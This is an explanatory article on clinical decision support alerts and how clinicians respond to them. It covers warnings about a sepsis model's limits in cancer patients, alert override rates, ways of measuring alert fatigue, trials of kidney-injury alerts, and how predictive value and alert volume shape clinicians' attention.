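# Alert fatigue and warnings about model limits in clinical decision support: do they change what clinicians do?

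## What are informational controls, and what must they achieve in a clinic?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, warnings or predictions during care. Most of it runs inside the electronic health record, the system in which hospital staff read notes and place orders. Examples in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (2023) include flu shot reminders, drug interaction warnings, alerts that a patient is starting to deteriorate, and suggested diagnoses. A 2016 US law excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

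Clinical decision support software works better for some patients than for others. A hospital that learns where the software performs poorly can tell clinicians. This is an informational control, a measure that lowers risk only by telling the user something, whether through a label, a training session, a warning or an explanation. The hospital can also apply a technical safeguard, which changes what the software shows or permits, regardless of what the user knows. Informational controls are quick to introduce and keep the software in use, but they work only if busy clinicians, who already override most alerts, notice the information and judge correctly how to act on it.

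### Rules, predictions and alerts

Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, divide decision support into knowledge-based systems, which follow explicit rules, and non-knowledge-based systems, which use machine learning or other statistical pattern recognition. Drug-interaction alerts are a familiar example of the rule-based kind. If a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and a doctor orders an antibiotic that strengthens its effect, the ordering system compares the new order with the medication list, finds a pair that its rules mark as dangerous, and shows an alert about bleeding. The rule has the form IF the patient takes drug A AND the new order is for drug B THEN show this message. A pharmacist can read the rule and predict when the alert will be unhelpful, for instance when the doctor has already lowered the warfarin dose to allow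 for the antibiotic.

A sepsis score, by contrast, comes from a predictive model, a statistical or machine-learning tool that estimates a patient's diagnosis or risk. Sepsis is organ dysfunction that arises from an infection, and early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals use these models to find it before it is obvious. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health-record company Epic Systems supplies to hundreds of US hospitals. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a score between 0 and 100 for each patient in the emergency department or on the wards, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medications, according to *Performance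 of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). It combines them using a large set of decision trees learned from past patients' data.

Nobody can read such a model the way the pharmacist reads the rule, so someone has to compare its scores with patients' outcomes, group by group, to learn where it fails. A known limitation is a documented condition, such as a patient group or a type of input, in which the model performs worse. For example, the Epic model's developer advises that scores from the first hour of care are unreliable if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded those scores from their analysis.

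An alert is a message that software raises about a patient or an order, using either a rule or a model. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) treats bedside monitor alarms separately because they come from a device that measures the patient's state and call for different responses. An alert is interruptive if the clinician must respond before going on. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* describes this form as a pop-up that needs action or acknowledgement. Passive messages require no response. Examples include a sepsis score in a column of the patient list, a coloured flag, and a dashboard the clinician can choose to open.

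An interruptive alert can be a soft stop, which the clinician can dismiss, or a hard stop, which blocks the action. Dismissing an alert and proceeding is called an override, and it may be the right or wrong decision. Reading an alert and acknowledging it are separate acts, and *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* distinguishes them in its account of how clinicians use these systems. A click in the computer's log therefore proves that someone closed the window, but not that anyone read the text.

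### The sepsis model and patients receiving cancer treatment

A hospital that uses a sepsis model of this kind might check it against its own records and find that it performs worse in patients receiving cancer treatment. This is plausible because chemotherapy can lower white blood cell counts, and a model that has learned mostly from other patients may misread a count that is low because of the drugs. Some evidence from real hospitals also points this way. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a research letter on nine hospitals, in which the Epic model did worse where more of the patients had cancer. The letter compared whole hospitals, and those with more cancer patients also had more sepsis and sicker patients, so it leaves open whether the scores were worse for the cancer patients themselves.

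The hospital has at least six options.

| Measure | What the clinician meets | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Email the staff | One message, away from the patient | Informational control |
| Add a label to the tool | A description of the weakness, for anyone who opens it | Informational control |
| Show a warning on each affected prediction | A note beside the score of every patient receiving cancer treatment | Informational control |
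| Withhold those predictions | No score for these patients | Technical safeguard |
| Change the alert threshold | Alerts that start at a higher or lower score | Technical safeguard |
| Switch the tool off | No score for anyone | Technical safeguard |

Withholding the affected predictions is a form of selective prediction, in which a model gives no output when its prediction is judged likely to mislead. This keeps misleading scores from clinicians but also withholds accurate ones, because a model that performs worse in a group is still right about many of its members. The patients affected here, children with cancer, also need watching because their risk of sepsis is high. *Prediction of attributable mortality in pediatric patients with cancer* (2023) attributes that risk to weakened immunity, chemotherapy damage to mucosal barriers, and the catheters that treatment requires.

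Lowering the alert threshold catches more sepsis but produces more false alarms, while raising it reduces false alarms but misses more cases. A lower threshold usually reduces the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. It also increases the number of alerts, and too many can cause alert fatigue, a lasting fall in appropriate responses. Moving the threshold in either direction does not make the model better at distinguishing a cancer patient with sepsis from one whose blood count is low for another reason.

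Some measures are hard to classify as either technical safeguards or informational controls. If the software withholds the score and shows a message instead ("no prediction: this patient is receiving cancer treatment"), the missing score is a technical safeguard and the message is an informational control. The clinician still has to interpret the missing score, and could take it to mean that the patient is at low risk. A warning in the form of a soft stop is also borderline, because it changes the sequence of clicks but any benefit depends on how the clinician interprets the text. Either type of measure can also address the same limitation. For the Epic model's first-hour problem, a hospital could train its staff to ignore scores that precede the blood count, or it could have the software leave the score blank until the count arrives.

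To put a warning on an individual prediction or withhold a score, the software has to know which patients are affected. For example, it may need a rule for whether a patient whose last chemotherapy was two months ago counts as receiving treatment, and a record that contains that date in a form a computer can use. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert meant to ensure vaccination for patients whose spleen had been removed. It relied on an entry in the problem list, but most of the patients whose records mentioned the operation had no such entry. An email avoids this problem because clinicians identify the affected patients themselves.

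### From a warning to a better decision

Research on warnings developed around product labels, factory signs and instruction manuals. Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010), in *Preface to the Special Issue*, set out the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, which organises much of this research. In the model, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, whose attention must switch to the warning and stay on it. The later stages are comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and finally behaviour. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, stress that processing can stop at any stage.

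For a warning about a model's limits to work, the clinician must receive it, notice it, understand it, remember it at the right moment, and act correctly.

Clinicians must first receive the warning, which is harder to ensure when hospital staff turn over. A doctor who joins a month after the warning email went out never gets it, and a label in the software's documentation reaches only those who look for it. Clinicians must then notice the warning. In *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) write that the first requirement of an effective warning is that it stand out from whatever else competes for attention, which is hard on a screen full of other alerts.

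To make a warning understandable, the same guidelines recommend four components: a signal word, a description of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it, and an instruction for avoiding it. The hospital could write "Caution", then state that the score is less reliable in patients receiving cancer treatment and that patients with a low score may still have sepsis. The instruction is harder to write. A sign about toxic fumes can specify which mask to wear, but a clinician can understand "Interpret with care" and still not know what to do. An instruction to examine the patient for infection whatever the score is closer to what the guidelines recommend.

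The options differ most in how much the clinician has to remember. Wogalter and colleagues advise placing a warning close to the hazard in both time and space. The email does neither, because the clinician reads it at a desk and may need it at a bedside weeks later, when a patient on chemotherapy has a reassuringly low score. A note beside the score nearly removes the need for memory, but it adds another message to the screen every time an affected patient's score appears, which makes the warning harder to notice.

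Clinical warnings differ from the ones on chemical drums in what it means to act correctly. Workplace research usually measures compliance, such as whether a worker puts on a mask, which is always the right thing to do. A clinician who has read that the sepsis score is less reliable in cancer patients has no such fixed action to take, because the score may well be correct for the patient in front of them. They have to use whatever else they know to decide how much weight to give it. Beliefs and motivation matter too. A doctor who has seen the model catch several cases may not believe the warning, and one who believes it may not have time for a second look.

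Losses add up across the five steps. If, for illustration, four out of five clinicians got through each step, regardless of what happened at the others, only about a third would get through all five.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following a model when it is wrong, which many studies call automation bias. Under-reliance is rejecting a model when it is right, which *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* discusses as algorithm aversion. Trust in the tool is therefore a poor goal in itself. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* describes the goal as appropriate reliance, with trust that matches the system's competence.

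Clinicians often can't tell from a model's output when it is unreliable. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen et al., 2019) describes a usually reliable model that keeps making confident predictions when given an unfamiliar kind of input, and a busy clinician who fails to question them. A warning is meant to prompt that questioning, but it can also make clinicians distrust correct predictions. A clinician who reads that a sepsis score is unreliable in cancer patients may stop using it for them altogether, even when it correctly identifies a septic patient whom everyone else has missed. They may even come to distrust it in patients without cancer, for whom it works as well as before.

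The balance can go in a formula. Let *e* be the share of affected patients for whom the prediction is wrong. Suppose the warning lowers the chance that a clinician follows a wrong prediction by *a*, and raises the chance that a clinician rejects a right one by *b*. Per patient, the warning then prevents *e* × *a* errors and causes (1 − *e*) × *b* new ones, so it reduces errors overall only if

*e* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *b*.

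If the model is still right about three affected patients in four, the warning has to cut over-reliance by more than three percentage points for each point of under-reliance it adds. The formula counts all errors equally, which no clinician would. Missed sepsis can kill, while a needless course of antibiotics usually does less harm, so a hospital might accept a warning that adds some less harmful errors. But the hospital needs to know both *a* and *b* to make that choice, and a study that gives clinicians only wrong predictions measures only *a*.

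Over-reliance also takes two forms, and a warning may help with only one of them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell et al., 2017) distinguishes commission errors, in which a person acts on a false alert, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because no alert appeared. In the sepsis example, treating a cancer patient for sepsis that is not there is a commission error, and overlooking sepsis because the score stayed low is an omission error. If the hospital attaches its warning to the alert, the warning can help only with commission errors, because a patient whose score never crosses the threshold triggers no alert.

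### What each type of study can show

In a vignette study, clinicians decide on written cases instead of treating patients. The researchers know the correct answer to every case, choose which predictions will be wrong, and randomly assign who sees a warning. They can therefore measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately and identify what caused any difference between groups. Lyell and colleagues used a similar design with prescribing scenarios, giving some participants correct alerts, some incorrect alerts, and some no decision support. Without the last group, they could not have told whether the software caused a participant's mistake or it would have happened anyway.

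Much of the evidence on how clinicians respond to AI advice, as opposed to how accurate the models are, comes from experiments of this kind. Their controlled conditions make them informative but also limit them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes this point about a related experiment in which radiologists read real mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product and made its suggestions wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. The review finds that the experiment has strong internal validity, meaning it gives good grounds for saying what caused the effect within it, but cautions against applying its figures to practice. Testing warnings this way raises a further problem, because participants usually receive the warning minutes before they need it, with few other alerts competing for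 their attention. This setup largely ensures that they receive, notice and remember the warning, so the experiment mainly tests the steps that follow.

Record-based observational studies use data that hospitals collect during ordinary care. They can cover many thousands of patients and show how often clinicians override alerts. The records rarely show whether an override was correct, so someone still has to review the chart to judge, for example, whether a doctor was right to dismiss a sepsis alert. Causes are also difficult to establish. If treatment improves after a hospital introduces a warning, the improvement may be due to the warning, a new staffing plan, or the season.

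The software can alter the data that researchers use to judge it. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly by looking for orders of antibiotics and body-fluid cultures. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which can then count as evidence that the alert was correct. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions of the model silently and compare them, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

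Randomized trials in live care randomly assign patients, clinicians or wards to get the warning, while treatment otherwise continues as usual. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a later difference in decisions or outcomes can be attributed to the warning, under real workload and with all five steps included. Such trials are possible with sepsis tools. Wong and colleagues cite a randomized quality improvement project that tested an early warning system in an emergency department. A trial of a warning about a model's limits would be harder to run well. A doctor who learns about the limitation from one patient will remember it with the next, so the trial would have to randomize clinicians or wards instead of individual patients. It would also need many wards or a long time, because only a small share of any hospital's patients are receiving cancer treatment, develop sepsis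 and get a wrong score. If the warning made no difference, the result alone would not show whether clinicians had missed it, forgotten it, or read it and decided to trust the score.

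## How often do clinicians override alerts, and when is that fatigue?

Clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), according to the most recent pooled estimate. It comes from *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an unreviewed preprint that gathered 44 studies of these alerts, 25 of which reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode them. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, published in 2024, estimated the override rate at 90% (85% to 95%).

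A hospital can't infer much about its own override rate from either average. The intervals describe uncertainty about the mean, but override rates in the preprint's individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the I² statistic, which estimates the share of variation between studies due to real differences rather than chance, was 100%. Both averages also concern medication alerts, which mostly follow fixed rules. Clinicians may treat an alert from a sepsis model differently, so the averages describe the workplace a new warning enters better than they predict how clinicians will respond to it.

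The override rate also depends on what researchers count as an override. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, studied passive medication alerts in a Seoul emergency department. An earlier study by the same group found an override rate of 61.9%, but it used only the computer log, in which a deleted order looks like an accepted alert. This time the researchers read the patients' records and found that many doctors had deleted the order and then placed it again, so they counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. The review raised the number of overrides among the 382 sampled alerts from 200 to 355, which means at least 155 of the 182 alerts that had seemed accepted were overridden.

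The researchers picked 20 frequently overridden alerts and drew nearly equal numbers from the two log categories, so the resulting rate of 92.9% is not the department's overall rate. It still suggests that rates based on logs alone can be too low.

### How many overrides are right?

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In most of the studies that judged whether overrides were appropriate, pharmacists or physicians compared them with published guidelines and the patient's record. Their judgments differed greatly by type of alert.

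| Type of alert | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83–100% | 7 |
| Duplicate drug | 82–98% | 2 |
| Drug outside the hospital's approved list | 57–83% | 2 |
| Dose | 44–89% | 3 |
| Drug interaction | 0–84% | 8 |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 14–57% | 2 |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for the patient's kidney function | 12–88% | 4 |

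These ranges come from the review's study-by-study figures, which differ in places from the ranges in its abstract. Overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were mostly justified, which suggests that hospitals could show fewer of those alerts at little risk. The ranges for interaction and kidney-function alerts are too wide to generalize from. Two intensive care studies by the same research group found that 27% of kidney-function overrides were appropriate in one period and 87.5% in a later one. O'Sullivan and colleagues found similarly wide variation for drug interactions, where the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

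Some of this spread probably reflects the alerts themselves, since users are more often right to dismiss alerts from a system that warns about trivial interactions. The rest may come from the criteria for judging whether an override was appropriate. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons doctors gave, but Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirmed that the monitoring took place. A reviewer who accepts the stated reason will count more overrides as appropriate than one who checks for the blood test. In one case in their review, a doctor overrode an alert about a patient's earlier reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin, saying the patient had taken it before without a reaction, and the patient developed a rash.

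Inappropriate overrides are associated with harm. In one of the intensive care studies, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriately overridden alerts, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriately overridden ones. The comparison probably overstates how many events heeding the alerts would have prevented, because a reviewer who considers an order dangerous is likely both to call the override inappropriate and to record a potential event.

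The override rate doesn't show any of this. Suppose two hospitals each show 100 alerts, and clinicians in both override 90. For simplicity, this example counts an override as wrong if the alert was correct and right if the alert was incorrect.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts that clinicians followed | 9 | 9 |
| Correct alerts that clinicians overrode (wrong overrides) | 1 | 41 |
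| Incorrect alerts that clinicians followed | 1 | 1 |
| Incorrect alerts that clinicians overrode (right overrides) | 89 | 49 |
| All overrides | 90 | 90 |

Clinicians at Hospitals A and B both override 90% of alerts, but the override rate alone doesn't show how many of those alerts were correct. Clinicians at Hospital A dismiss one of their ten correct alerts, while those at Hospital B, where half the alerts are correct, dismiss 41 of their 50. Hospital A has attentive staff but poor alerts, so a campaign to make its doctors take alerts more seriously would mainly lead them to follow more false ones.

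A doctor can be right to override a correct alert, for instance when no alternative drug exists and the patient will have regular blood tests. Park and colleagues therefore judged the alert and the response separately. Only 28 of their 382 alerts were relevant to the patient, a positive predictive value of 7.3%. Doctors responded appropriately to 92.4% of all the alerts, but inappropriately to 15 of the 28 relevant ones.

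Even these verdicts are uncertain. Agreement between reviewers, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded appropriately. The studies in Poly and colleagues' review reported values from 0.79 to 0.97. One likely reason for the gap is that the passive alerts in Seoul didn't record doctors' reasons for overriding them, so reviewers had to infer those reasons.

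### When is an override a sign of fatigue?

Even a wrong override may not be due to fatigue. The doctor may have misjudged the risk, disagreed with the guideline behind the alert, or misread a badly written message, all of which can happen the first time a doctor sees an alert. Fatigue is a decline in responsiveness to alerts over time, so even a high override rate from a single month isn't enough to identify it.

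Whether overrides come from fatigue affects what a hospital should do. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 2014 outpatient study in which doctors overrode some types of alert far more often than others. Poly and colleagues report that doctors in that study overrode 85% of alerts about drugs outside the approved list and 60% of drug-interaction alerts, but that only 12% of the interaction overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues reason that tired clinicians would dismiss every type at a similar rate. These doctors seem to have underestimated interactions in particular, perhaps because the alerts were badly designed. If so, making the severity of an interaction clearer might help more than showing fewer alerts, which could suppress some that patients need.

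That reasoning is suggestive, but it doesn't test for fatigue. Fatigue could cause uneven override rates if clinicians tired of the type of alert they see most. Rates could also be equal without fatigue if all the alerts were equally poor.

Ray and colleagues looked for definitions of alert fatigue in published systematic reviews. Of the 22 reviews they found that reported some statistic about alerts to clinicians, only one gave an operational definition, meaning a stated criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in, which measures a suspected cause of fatigue and not the condition itself. Twelve of the 22 reviews reported how many alerts fired and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues searched only for reviews, so individual studies may contain better definitions.

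Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an established baseline and after controlling for other influences on how clinicians respond. Counting appropriate responses avoids blaming clinicians for dismissing false alarms. The baseline separates clinicians who have changed from those who always ignored the alert, and requiring the fall to last helps to rule out temporary causes such as a busy winter or short staffing. They present the measure as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet validated it, for example by checking whether such falls are steeper where clinicians receive more alerts.

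To use the measure, a hospital would need records that few hospitals keep in one place. For every alert, it would have to store what the clinician saw, who responded and when, and what they ordered over the next two days, because the Seoul study shows that a re-entered order can hide an override. Reviewers would have to judge a random sample of responses, including accepted alerts, against written criteria that stayed the same in every period. The hospital would also need the number of alerts each clinician received, along with staffing and patient numbers, to separate exposure to alerts from general workload.

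The baseline is hard to obtain. In a hospital that has shown alerts for ten years, staff may have tired of them long before anyone started counting, and their responses could then stay poor without falling further. The start of a new alert offers a cleaner baseline, as does the arrival of new staff, although new doctors also become more skilled over the same months. A hospital about to add a warning to its sepsis scores could measure responses from the first day, but other alerts would already have shaped its clinicians' habits.

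The proposed measure is also weak when most alerts are false. If the doctors in the Seoul sample had dismissed all 382 alerts without reading them, they would have been right about the 354 irrelevant ones, an appropriate response rate of 92.7%. Their actual rate was 92.4%. Because ignoring every alert would have barely changed the overall rate, a hospital where most alerts are false would have to track responses to correct alerts separately.

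The measurement therefore takes much more work. A standard sample-size calculation shows that detecting a fall in appropriate responses from 85% to 75% takes about 250 responses in each period. If only 7.3% of alerts are correct, reviewers would have to go through about 3,400 alerts to find 250 correct ones. The real number would be higher, because the calculation assumes that responses are independent, and responses from the same doctor are not.

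### When clinicians respond and patients do no better

Even when clinicians respond to an alert, it may not help the patient. Trials of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, are a good test of this because these alerts are less prone than most to false alarms. The software detects a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, and that rise is part of the standard definition of the condition.

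Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, ran the largest of these trials, a double-blind comparison of an electronic alert with usual care without an alert. The trial's public dataset record, *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), lists 6,030 adult inpatients in six hospitals, four of them teaching hospitals. The main outcome, worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days, occurred in 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), according to the summary in the NHS's *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*.

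Physician's Weekly reported that in the trial's two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those without an alert. The trial found no overall difference, and subgroups often show large gaps by chance, so this result does not establish that the alerts caused any deaths. Still, the gap is too large to ignore for a hospital that assumes an extra alert can do no harm, especially one similar to these two.

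The alerts in this trial changed care only slightly. Doctors ordered more urine tests and creatinine measurements, and documented the kidney injury more often. The null result may therefore have occurred either because clinicians paid too little attention to the alerts or because the care the alerts prompted did not help.

A later trial in Nanjing separates these explanations better. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) sent alerts to clinicians' mobile phones, with general advice such as stopping unnecessary drugs that damage the kidneys. To prevent alert fatigue, they limited messages to three per patient. The analysis covered 2,208 patients in one teaching hospital.

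Clinicians acted on these messages. Within two days, 82.6% of patients in the alert group had received new intravenous fluids, compared with 61.8% under usual care, and the share who had a urine test rose from 13.0% to 36.2%. Exposure to non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, painkillers that can harm the kidneys, fell from 11.0% to 5.0% over three days. Inattention therefore can't explain why the two groups did not differ significantly in the change in kidney function over the following week or in deaths within 28 days (35.6% in the alert group and 34.0% under usual care).

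One weakness of the Nanjing trial is that the researchers excluded more than half of the 4,536 patients after randomizing them, because the system could not screen out every ineligible patient in advance. The trial took place in a single teaching hospital, so it also could not show whether the deaths in the American non-teaching hospitals were a chance finding.

A more specific alert has done somewhat better. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) limited the alert to patients with kidney injury who were taking a drug that might make it worse, so it concerned a decision the doctor could make at once. The trial included more than 5,000 patients, according to *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, Zoler's (2022) report from the conference where the team presented it. Clinicians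 stopped the drugs more often, but clinical outcomes improved only in a subgroup. That finding deserves the same caution as the harm in the earlier trial's subgroup.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies, six of them randomized, with 41,837 patients and found a similar pattern. Alerts made no significant difference to deaths (relative risk 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). Patients in the alert groups were less likely to progress to a worse stage of kidney injury, but results differed between the randomized and non-randomized studies. Patients in the alert groups were also more likely to have dialysis (relative risk 1.16), though the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. The increase could mean that doctors started necessary treatment sooner or that they treated patients who would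 have recovered without it.

Drug-interaction alerts, which clinicians see far more often, have less evidence of this kind. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues gathered assessed clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review with searches to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patients as unproven. If a hospital lowers its override rate from 90% to 70%, its clinicians are behaving differently, but their patients may not be better off.

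### The alerts already on the screen

A doctor who sees a new alert has usually dismissed others that day. The number dismissed may affect whether the new alert works, but trials rarely report it. The preprint *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomized trials of decision support inside electronic health records. Only six mentioned whether the site already had other decision support tools. Of the 96 trials that tested alerts, 14 either measured alert fatigue or asked about it in a user survey.

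Without that information, a hospital can't tell how a published result applies to its own wards. An alert that worked where doctors saw three a day may fail where they see fifty. It is also hard to tell which users an alert worked for, because only seven trials broke down their results by type of user. None of the trials recorded whether the alert appeared while the clinician was working on the decision it concerned or interrupted some other task.

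The trials' main outcomes are another limitation. Of the 106 trials, 65 reported a positive main result, but 60 had a main outcome that measured only the process of care, such as whether a doctor placed the recommended order. The Nanjing kidney alerts would have counted as a success by that kind of measure.

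## Why do clinicians stop responding to alerts, and what restores their attention?

Most alerts about a rare condition are false, even when the model behind them is fairly accurate. The positive predictive value depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model correctly leaves alone. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition. The formula is

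positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

The numerator is the share of all patients who trigger a true alert, and the denominator adds those who trigger a false one.

Suppose a sepsis model runs on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom develop sepsis. With a sensitivity of 80%, it flags 16 of those 20. With a specificity of 90%, it also flags 98 of the 980 patients without sepsis. Only 16 of the 114 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 14%.

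| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Sensitivity rises from 80% to 100% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Specificity rises from 90% to 98% | 16 | about 20 | 45% |
| Prevalence rises from 2% to 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |

Raising the specificity to 98% removes about 78 false alerts and triples the predictive value, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 49 to one, but more than half of the remaining alerts are still false. Raising the sensitivity hardly helps, because there are only four more septic patients to find.

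Ignoring most alerts can therefore be a reasonable response. Checking one patient takes time from others, so a clinician gains by responding only if

positive predictive value × benefit of a correct response > cost of one check.

If 14% of alerts are correct, finding one septic patient has to justify more than seven checks, compared with just over two if 45% are correct. If a check takes ten minutes, responding to all 114 alerts takes 19 hours, and at the 14% rate clinicians spend more than 16 of those hours on patients without sepsis.

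Sepsis is dangerous enough that seven checks to find one case may be worthwhile, and one clinician in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found false positives tolerable when the stakes were high. But an alert helps only if it gives the clinician new information. If staff have already recognized half of the 16 cases, the 114 alerts identify only eight new ones, and clinicians make about 14 checks for each. Another clinician in the same study said of the hospital's sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

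### Overload and desensitization

Clinicians sometimes ignore alerts without weighing whether they are worth the effort. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two mechanisms that could cause alert fatigue. In cognitive overload, clinicians receive more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort for relevance. Desensitization occurs when repeated exposure to an alert makes them respond to it less and less, even if the total number of alerts is manageable. A hospital would treat overload by removing uninformative alerts or simplifying the work, and desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

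Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas in the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of community health centres in and around New York City. The records, from January 2010 to June 2013, contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, cancer screening and diabetes tests, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year.

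If overload matters, clinicians should accept a smaller share of alerts when they have more work, more complex patients or more uninformative alerts. The team had more than a million alerts, too many to judge by hand, so it used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative ones. A repeat was an alert that came up again for the same clinician and patient within a year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

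Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept reminders for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. These are relative reductions, so one more reminder per visit would lower acceptance from, for example, 20% to 14%. Acceptance was unrelated to the number of patients a clinician saw or visits they handled, which suggests that a full schedule alone doesn't explain why clinicians dismiss reminders. Acceptance of drug alerts also appeared to fall with repetition, but this result was less certain. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so there was almost no room for a decline.

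These figures compare clinicians with one another and don't show what happens when a hospital adds a reminder. Clinicians who accept few reminders could also accumulate more reminders and more repeats as a result, because a dismissed reminder may come back at the next visit. Repeated dismissal can also be sound judgement. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient, as one would expect if the patient had declined the vaccine. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which doesn't fit a simple account of overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor explains this, such as patients who take many drugs.

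If clinicians become desensitized to a new reminder, acceptance should peak early and then decline. Only six newly introduced reminders had enough data to test this, with responses from 46 clinicians. One followed the expected pattern, but it was a flu vaccine reminder, and the decline could also reflect that patients who come in late in the season have often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear trend. The test was small, and these clinicians were already receiving thousands of messages a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before any of the six appeared.

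Responses did decline in other studies. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomized study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) followed 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital for 18 months and recorded 2.7 million medication alerts. The override rate began to rise around month 12, and doctors' rates averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts, so volume and repeated exposure may reinforce each other. Ancker and colleagues included reminders with as little as six months of data, which is too short to show a change that begins after a year.

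A rising override rate could also mean that doctors have learned which alerts to ignore. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. It sorted 67 studies of hospital decision support by how long each system had been in use. Clinicians rarely doubted the accuracy of the data behind a recommendation until the system had been in use for at least seven months, when they also understood it better. In studies of systems in use for two to five years, clinicians often described weighing recommendations against their own judgement and rejecting those that didn't fit. Clinicians still complained of alert fatigue after more than five years, although some reported less of it once their hospitals had modified the alerts.

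The review can't show how far fatigue explains the declines that Cha and colleagues, among others, observed. Most of its studies used surveys or interviews, and they examined different systems that had been in use for different lengths of time instead of following the same clinicians over time. Twenty-eight of the 67 took place in the first six months of a system's use. No study examined how new staff adopt a system that is already running.

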